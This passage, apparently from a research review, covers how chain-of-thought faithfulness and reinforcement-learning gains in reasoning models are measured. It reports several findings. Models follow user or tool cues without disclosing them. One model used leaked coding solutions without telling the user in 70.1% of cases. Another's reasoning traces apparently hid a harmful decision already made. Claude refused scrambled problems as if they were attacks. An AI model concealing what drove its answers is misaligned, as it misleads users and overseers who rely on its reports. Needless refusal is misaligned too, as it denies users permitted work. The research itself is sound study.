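A model may also disclose a hint when it appears in one place but not when the same wording appears in another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models. The models received scenarios, such as a county-board vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's preferences. The cue was either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool, such as a set of emails. The paper counted a trace only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; a mention alone was not enough. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

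Some of the answers may have matched the cue by accident. Each scenario appears with two opposite preferences, so a model that always took a side but ignored the cue would match it half the time. The 15 models together matched it in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios in which the model took no side when given no cue. In any accidental matches that remain, the cue did not influence the answer, so the model had no influence to disclose.

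Their second measure is useful for comparisons before and after training. It multiplies the share of answers that follow the cue, CFR, by the share of those answers whose traces do not state the decision:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR),

where VCR is the share whose traces do state it. Suppose a hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers before training, and 150 of those traces disclose it. After training, the hint changes only 100 answers, and 40 traces disclose it. The acknowledgement rate has fallen from 50% to 40%, which looks like a loss of faithfulness. But undisclosed influence has fallen from 15% of all questions to 6%.

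### Predicting answers to altered questions

Counterfactual simulation doesn't require a definition of an acknowledgement. A reader, usually another language model, sees a question with the model's trace and answer, and predicts how the model would answer an altered question. Trace B strikes out the sixes in 16/64, so a reader would predict that the model simplifies 13/39 to 1/9. If it does, the trace has revealed the model's real method, even though that method is wrong. A good score is therefore evidence that the trace is faithful, but little evidence that the reasoning is valid.

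Some predictions are easy to make without the trace, so a second reader should make them from only the question and the answer. The difference between the two readers' accuracy shows how much the trace helped.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models to do better on this test. In its main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question omits only that cue. Every question has two options, so if the trace attributes the answer to the cue, the reader can infer that the model would have chosen the other option without it.

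Most cues don't change the answer, so a reader who always predicted "no influence" would often be right. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised).

The reader who always predicts "no influence" detects no influenced answers and scores zero.

When a trace misleads the reader, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers keep a rewrite only if it leads the reader to the right prediction. Training then makes the rewritten traces more probable and the originals less so. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The reader who saw only the answers scored about the same as before, so the gain came from the traces.

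In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong for someone to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act rude but minor and answered no. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no again. Its trace had become more revealing, but the user's opinion still determined its answer.

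The gains were much smaller for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that recommend an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argue against one. The two kinds of cue changed similar shares of answers (22% and 18%), so weaker influence doesn't explain the difference. Hase and Potts suggest that the model may handle negation poorly.

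They also trained models on more general alterations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. This training raised the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from more predictable answers rather than from the traces. Training on one kind of alteration did not help with the other.

### When following hints earns the reward

Ordinary RLVR can teach a model to use hints without mentioning them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a small Gemma model on multiplication and division problems, each with a number that "a Stanford professor guessed". The guess was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that always copied the guess would be as accurate as one that ignored it and calculated correctly 75% of the time.

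| Method | Accuracy when the hint is right | Accuracy when the hint is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every hint | 100% | 0% | 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 0% = 75% |
| Calculate, with 75% success | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Overall accuracy leveled off near 75%. Meanwhile, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, which means that much of its improvement came from learning to follow the professor's hints. Few of its traces contained the hinted number.

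That last measure has a weakness, because it counts any trace containing the hinted number. When the hint is right, a model that calculates the answer properly will write the same number without using the hint. Jia and colleagues therefore added a better test. They changed the hinted number either in the question or in the trace and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. From the sizes of these shifts, K(trace) and K(question), they calculated

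[K(trace) − K(question)] / [K(trace) + K(question)].

A score of +1 means only the number in the trace affects the answer, and −1 means only the number in the question does. During ordinary training the score became increasingly negative, which suggests that the hint affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

The researchers then changed the training so that only the tokens of the trace directly contributed to the model's weight updates. With this method, which they call CoT Gradient, the hinted number appeared in the traces much more often and the score stayed near or above zero. The model also became considerably more accurate on problems with wrong hints, so part of the change was an improvement in the answers.

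### Better reasoning or a habit of disclosure?

A higher acknowledgement rate does not by itself mean better reasoning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the influence of a user's opinion as a failure of invariance, since an irrelevant change to the question should leave the answer as it was. They distinguish training that makes a model's description of itself match its behaviour from training that makes its behaviour match the description. Only the second kind would stop the model from deferring to the user about the doughnut. (If a cue is good evidence, as a professor who is right 75% of the time may be, using it isn't necessarily a fault.)

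A third possibility is that the model has learned to report that a hint influenced its answer whether or not it did. The table uses invented numbers to show how these outcomes would differ on 1,000 questions with an irrelevant hint.

| | Answers changed by the hint | Influence admitted when the answer changed | Influence claimed when it did not | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 30% | 2% | 54% |
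| After: more robust reasoning | 50 | 30% | 2% | 54% |
| After: more accurate self-description | 200 | 90% | 3% | 93% |
| After: habit of disclosure | 200 | 90% | 90% | 30% |

The acknowledgement rate alone does not distinguish the last two rows, so a paper that reported only that rate would not show the improvement in the second. Researchers also need to report how many answers the hint changed and how often the model claims an influence that did not exist.

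Hase and Potts's models did not report influence indiscriminately. On a set of questions about logical entailment, the reader wrongly inferred influence in fewer than 3% of the unaffected cases. The training also helped with cues absent from the training data. But a model could do fairly well with a simple rule, such as reporting influence whenever its answer agrees with a suggestion. A stricter test would use only answers that agree with the cue, and check whether the traces distinguish answers the cue changed from those the model would have given anyway. The failure on cues that argue against an answer also suggests that the models learned something narrower than a general ability to report what influenced them.

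What a model discloses can also change without training. Hase and Potts found that describing the simulation test in the prompt made Qwen3-235B-A22B's traces more informative, though training had a larger effect. The model was therefore already able to disclose at least some of what it had left out.

A second experiment by Jia and colleagues shows most clearly that models can perform similarly but differ in how often they disclose their use of hints. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics without hints, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with CoT Gradient, and then added wrong hints at test time. The two versions were equally accurate on problems without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But among the answers that followed a hint, the share that acknowledged it fell during ordinary training and remained stable with CoT Gradient.

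The decline contrasts with the modest rise that Chen and colleagues found during reinforcement learning. The models, hints and classifiers all differed, so the two results don't establish a general direction. Measures of faithfulness can disagree even within one study. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training on logic problems raised accuracy and slightly improved the result on a test that cuts traces short, but acknowledgement of hints fell 1.7% below the starting model's level.

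### What the laboratories report

Leading developers now include related measurements in their system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. In one of several kinds of test for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a second model read Astra's traces and judged whether an added hint or similar change had influenced Astra's behaviour. OpenAI combined the results from the different kinds of test into a score similar to G-mean. Astra scored lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because its traces were shorter, omitted more of the evidence and were more often nearly empty.

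In health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted the answers of Astra, the newer model, while its traces gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's traces disclosed the opinion's influence less than Sol's did, even when the traces were equally long. But Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Evaluators who read only the traces would therefore disagree with those who read only the final answers about which model disclosed more.

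Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, includes a score for "unfaithful thinking" based on about 4,100 automated investigations per model. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic defines unfaithful thinking as behaviour in the trace that would surprise someone who had seen only the user-facing output, so a model that followed a hint without mentioning it in either the trace or the output would not count as unfaithful.

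In a separate honesty test, Anthropic left solutions to coding tasks where Mythos 5.1 could find them. In 70.1% of cases, the model used a leaked solution without telling the user. This figure covers only the final message, so the trace may still have mentioned the source.

Anthropic also used a method that translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the translation suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it. If the translation is accurate, the model had already made the decision it appears to be weighing in the trace, and a reader could not discover this from the text. But most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had already flagged them, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

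## Comparison runs and fair baselines

Tests of a model's traces can show that they changed, but not which part of the training changed them. To find out, a researcher can do a comparison run, which repeats the training with one ingredient altered. If the gain stays the same, the original ingredient was not necessary for it. Yu and colleagues did such a run when they trained models to answer without a trace. To set a fair baseline, which needs no second training run, the researcher gives the starting model a suitable prompt and as many attempts as the trained model, and credits the training only with any gain beyond that baseline.

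| Comparison | What would explain an equal gain |
|---|---|
| Reward for format only | Better formatting, or other habits that come with it |
| Random or wrong rewards | Strengthening of what the model already tended to write |
| Training on traces from other problems | Something other than the content of the traces |
| Starting model with a better prompt | An ability that the original prompt did not bring out |
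| Starting model with equal attempts | Extra attempts |

### Rewards for format, wrong answers and coin tosses

The best-known comparison runs are in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, using a different reward each time. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before these runs.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
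|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from the correct reward. The model can't have learned any mathematics from those rewards, because a coin toss contains no information about it.

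The result depends heavily on the model family. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when right answers earned the reward. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a training method only on Qwen models, which many RLVR papers had done.

"Spurious Rewards" traced much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain to its habit of writing Python. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. With every reward, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more. On average, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code even more often but was more accurate without it,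 so strengthening the habit could not help that model.

The format reward was meant to isolate the benefit of putting answers in the box, but it also made the model write more code, so it is an imperfect control. When the researchers withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, the format reward stopped improving accuracy. Rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation for the gains.

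With the correct reward, the share of solutions with code rose at first but later fell, as the model became more accurate in solutions written in words. The two runs may therefore have reached their scores by partly different routes, so subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 doesn't show that only 7.7 points came from learning mathematics. The coin-toss run does show that a gain of about 20 points on this model and this test isn't evidence of better reasoning.

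### How a coin toss can train a model

With random rewards, the advantages average zero, but the updates don't cancel out because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move while the model trains on one batch of solutions. If the limit is 20%, training can only lower a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and can only raise it once it has fallen by more than 20%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either limit, so the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this token never reaches its upper limit, and the limits can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

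Shao and colleagues removed the limit in three ways, and random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs without the limit still did well by chance, so the evidence is noisy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that limited updates with random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are, and do not use information in the reward.

### Problems the model had seen before

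If random rewards strengthen what a model was already likely to write, they may also strengthen memorized answers when the test is familiar. Wu and colleagues checked for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The most convincing comparison is between two years of the same competition, which should be similar in difficulty and style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME problems from 2024 but none from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data.

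The researchers then trained the model on problems that could not have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, and close answers earned partial credit. Only the correct reward produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversing the correct reward quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, was the main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. Their evidence that the test was contaminated is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. The starting model was also less certain of its next token on the 10-step expressions, with a typical probability of about 0.5. By their own account of the limits, this uncertainty alone would make random rewards ineffective, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

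*Spurious Rewards* reports evidence both for and against contamination. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, as we would expect from contamination. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers can't explain. The model may have remembered answers to some problems and methods for solving others.

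*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the cause of the gains and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that memory caused the gains, so the study can't confirm that it did. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues emphasise the bias from GRPO's limits, and say that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

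### Training on traces from the wrong problem

A control can also vary the content of the training examples. In *Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 study from Kambhampati's group, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps A* took to solve it, and a correct path. A* is a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest estimated total path length. A program could therefore check the traces that the trained models wrote.

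For the comparison run, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze kept its correct path but got the search record of an unrelated maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as those in training.

| Kind of maze | Training examples | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Paths only | 10.0% | – |
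| Without loops | Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Paths and shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Paths and correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Paths and shuffled traces | 89.1% | 0% |

Training on traces helped greatly with mazes without loops, even when the traces came from different mazes. Mixing matched and mismatched traces worked less well. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a few traces were shuffled and recovered when most were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

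They also applied GRPO to the trained models. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Any extra difficulty in the newly solved mazes can't fully explain this drop, because the share of all mazes solved with a valid trace also fell, from 45.6% to 38.7%. With mazes without loops, the share of valid traces stayed at 97% to 98%.

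These results show that a gain in accuracy from training on traces doesn't prove that the model learned the method in them. The model trained on correct traces may still have used them, since two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. To test whether either model used its trace, researchers would have to cut or corrupt it. The validity check is also strict, since one illegal step fails a trace of thousands of tokens. The researchers report largely consistent results for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, but mazes are far from the open-ended problems people use such models for.

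An older experiment suggests that an irrelevant trace could help by giving a model more computing steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to write a row of dots in place of a trace. On two algorithmic tasks, the models solved problems that they could not solve when they answered immediately. Dots have no content, so the benefit must have come from the extra steps. But the models had difficulty learning to use the dots and needed specially designed training data. That may be why dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, which had no such training. Shuffled traces might also help by adding computing steps, but the maze results don't establish this.

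### What the starting model could already do

Before starting a second training run, researchers can check whether a better prompt produces the same gain. Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4%. None of these changes can be a gain in ability, because no training took place.

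In the 2025 blog post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, for this problem. They compared the papers' scores for starting models with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores, likely because of unsuitable sampling settings, short length limits and programs that failed to recognise correct answers, among other causes. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly measured starting model.

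*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standardised MATH-500 score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With that score as the baseline for the results in *Spurious Rewards*, the gain from the correct reward falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards falls to 6.5, and the gain from the format reward disappears.

These revised gains are rough because they are calculated from scores in two different evaluation setups. A better setup might also raise the trained models' scores. The audit shows that the original papers did not establish the size of their gains, but it does not show that the gains were zero. Measuring them requires running both models in the same setup.

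### Noise on a 30-problem benchmark

Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance on each problem, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

or about 9 points. For the difference between two such models with one run each, it is √2 times as large, about 13 points. A gain of 10 points could therefore easily be luck. On 500 problems, the standard error of one score is only 2.2 points.

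Repeating the test with new random seeds removes only part of this uncertainty, because more runs measure how well a model does on these 30 problems, not how well it would do on others. If the model has an even chance of solving each problem, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from 9 points to 3. But if it solves the same 15 problems every time and never solves the others, its score is 50% with every seed, and the standard error on 30 new problems of the same kind would still be 9 points.

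Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature could shift accuracy by up to 15 points too, and running the same model on different hardware changed it by up to 8. They then tested a range of trained models in one setup, averaging ten runs for each AIME set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, scored 28.7%. Open-RS3, which other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 29.7%. Given the spread across seeds, the standard error of this one-point difference is about 2 points. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, scored 37.0%, a gain of about three standard errors.

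Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no meaningful gain. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model that had not been distilled. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%. But the same run barely changed accuracy on AIME 2025, which was 8.7% before training and 8.8% after. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such gaps between old and new tests as overfitting. Improvements from SFT on reasoning traces carried over better to the newer problems.

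### Equal budgets and unanswered questions

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested many published models with the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. They averaged the scores from 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The table combines their results for models before and after training.

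| Trained model | Originally reported | Equal budget | Starting model, equal budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | 31.2% | −0.2 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | +0.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | 31.2% | +7.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | 15.6% | +35.9 |

Some gains disappear in a fair comparison, while others clearly remain. The remaining gains are in single-attempt accuracy, so they could still come from better selection among solutions the starting model could already produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. For s1.1-7B, a model trained by SFT on reasoning traces, the lead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

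Accuracy can also rise because a model stops saying "I don't know". Suppose a model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. After training, it attempts all 1,000, gets the same 100 right and guesses correctly on 50 of the questions it had skipped. Its overall accuracy rises from 10% to 15%, but its accuracy on the 500 questions it attempted both times stays at 20%, and its wrong answers increase from 400 to 850.

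Tu and colleagues looked for this pattern in factual questions. In their results, shared accuracy is accuracy on only the questions that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
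| 14B model after reasoning SFT | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B model after reasoning SFT | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B model after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen models attempted far more questions after training but were no more accurate on the questions they attempted both before and after. Nearly all of the increase in attempts was already present after SFT, so reinforcement learning did not cause it. DeepSeek-R1 also attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was better calibrated and more accurate on the questions both models attempted, so its improvement went beyond answering more often.

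Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR:

- Both models get the same sampling budget, and the paper shows accuracy as the number of attempts grows, with at least three seeds.
- The paper reports unanswered questions, shared accuracy and calibration. If it uses an LLM judge, it also reports how much the scores change with the judge's prompt.
- The researchers check every benchmark for contamination, and include at least one that shows no sign of it.

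This standard would have prevented most of the errors in the audits. But it covers only whether the answers really improved, so a paper could meet it without checking any step of a trace.

### Gains that more sampling does not recover

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that these controls expose weak training runs, not a limit of the method. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that when solutions are short, problems are narrow and only the final answer earns a reward, training mostly sharpens what a model already does. In their experiments, models rewarded only for the final answer rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. When they also rewarded progress at intermediate steps, the trained model solved many of these problems. They argue that training can lead a model to combine skills it already has, such as proposing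 a solution and checking it, into long sequences that it would almost never have produced before.

Tu and colleagues cite other reports of this kind. In one project, ProRL, researchers trained a model for much longer than usual, with periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. They reported solutions that they could not obtain by sampling the starting model, with the largest gains where that model had struggled most. Another project gave extra reward for correct but improbable solutions, and the trained model proved more theorems when given many attempts. Even Wu and colleagues, who attributed the spurious gains to contamination, found that training with the correct reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above the starting model's best of 16 attempts on fresh arithmetic problems.

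Failure in a fixed number of attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256. Among 100 such problems, it would seem unable to solve about 77, and a training run that only made the rare successes common would appear to have taught the model to solve them. The arithmetic result has the same weakness, since 16 attempts are few. The evidence is better if the trained model keeps a steady lead as the number of attempts grows, especially if the starting model's curve has levelled off. Even then, the new solutions may rest on unsound steps unless a program such as a proof assistant checks them.

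## Altered problems and questions without an answer key

Striking out the shared digit correctly simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, but it also turns 17/74 into 1/4, and 17/74 can't be simplified. Altering a problem in this way tests robustness. A program can compare the new answers with a new key, so the test doesn't need a human rater or an LLM judge, and more polished wording can't by itself make a wrong answer right. The test also works if the developer keeps the model's traces secret.

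The alteration has to make the shortcut fail. Changing "Simplify 16/64" to "Simplify 16/64 for Ana's homework" doesn't do this, because a model that strikes out the sixes will still get 1/4. Rewording can expose a model that recognises a problem by its phrasing, but you need new numbers to expose one that has stored the answer or relies on a coincidence in the digits.

### New numbers, extra clauses and scrambled text

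GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, made such tests widely known. It uses templates to generate new versions of 100 grade-school problems, and its main set changes names and numbers (*Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, 2026). Its most striking result came from adding a clause that seems relevant but isn't. For example, a problem might say that Ana buys 12 pens and gives away 4, and also mention that 3 of the pens are blue. A model that has learned to use every number may subtract the 3 as well. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) cites a fall in accuracy of up to 65% from a single such clause.

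Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity and ran them on four older models, including o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The stronger models handled rewording, typos and layout changes well. But contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the task, eventually pushed every model below 80% of its normal accuracy. All four also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. The failures under contradictory instructions are weak evidence about mathematical method, because they depend on whose instructions the model follows.

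In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AIME problems after scrambling the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. In nearly every case, they told the model how to undo the change.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
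| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came from refusals, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The two smaller open models really did fail the problems, but many of those failures were probably failures to decode the text. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid.

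The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are more informative, because they show that these models don't depend on the usual layout of a problem. The models could still be recalling memorised answers, though, since decoding the text gives them the original problem with its original numbers.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports that frontier models lose accuracy when olympiad problems are altered, for example by renaming variables, adding irrelevant information or putting the same mathematics in a different setting. It presents these drops as examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

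### Drops that chance can produce

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) altered names and number formats in 677 GSM8K problems and counted "flips", in which a model solves the original problem but not the altered one. Some flips would occur even if the alterations made no difference. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each version, and its errors on the two are unrelated, it will flip on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the pairs. On another 9%, it will fail the original and solve the altered version. Flips therefore show that the altered problems are harder for the model only when there are more flips than changes in the opposite direction.

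The same caution applies to scores that require repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four attempts in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, so occasional random errors could account for much of the fall. The errors matter to a user who needs a reliable system, whatever their cause, but they are not evidence of a shortcut.

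A claim about training also needs both versions of the test before and after the training, as in this invented example.

| | Original problems | Altered problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| After training | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The model now solves 50% more altered problems than it did before training, so it has improved on problems it can't have memorised. The drop has also doubled, which a critic could present as a loss of robustness, but the fairest summary is that 20 of the 30 points gained on the original problems carried over to the altered ones. Golsefid, Golikov and colleagues, and Kelly and colleagues all tested finished models, so their results can't be used to fill in the first row of such a table, which gives the scores before training.

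### Riddles without the trick

An alteration can also change the kind of thinking a question requires while leaving it looking familiar. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. The researchers removed the trick from each riddle by changing a few words. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

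| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. In a completion test like the one Wu and colleagues ran on MATH-500, some models reproduced up to 43% of the genuine riddles almost word for word. Models were more accurate on riddles they had memorised, but less accurate on the altered versions of those riddles. This pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy alone, because we wouldn't expect it if the altered riddles were merely harder.

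However, the researchers collected no responses with thinking mode on, and the prompt asked only for an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they answer almost at once. With a long trace, they might have noticed that nothing about Monday needs explaining, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did even without one.

Models can also use shortcuts on tests that researchers designed to prevent them. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new picture. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape in every picture happens to be red. A model that keeps the red shape will get full marks. Researchers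 can't tell from final-answer accuracy which rule the model used until they add a picture in which the largest shape is blue.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Another way to alter a problem is to keep its rules and make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with four puzzles and used simulators to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

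On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached the size where their accuracy collapsed, reasoning models wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong within 50 moves with 12, which is hard to reconcile with applying a method consistently.

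Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections.

The first objection was about length. At roughly 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But most models failed before nine disks, when a full list of moves still fits easily. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stop early on purpose, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early can't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe in their revised paper. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and cutting an answer short would not produce an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues did, however, remove puzzles with more than 12 disks.

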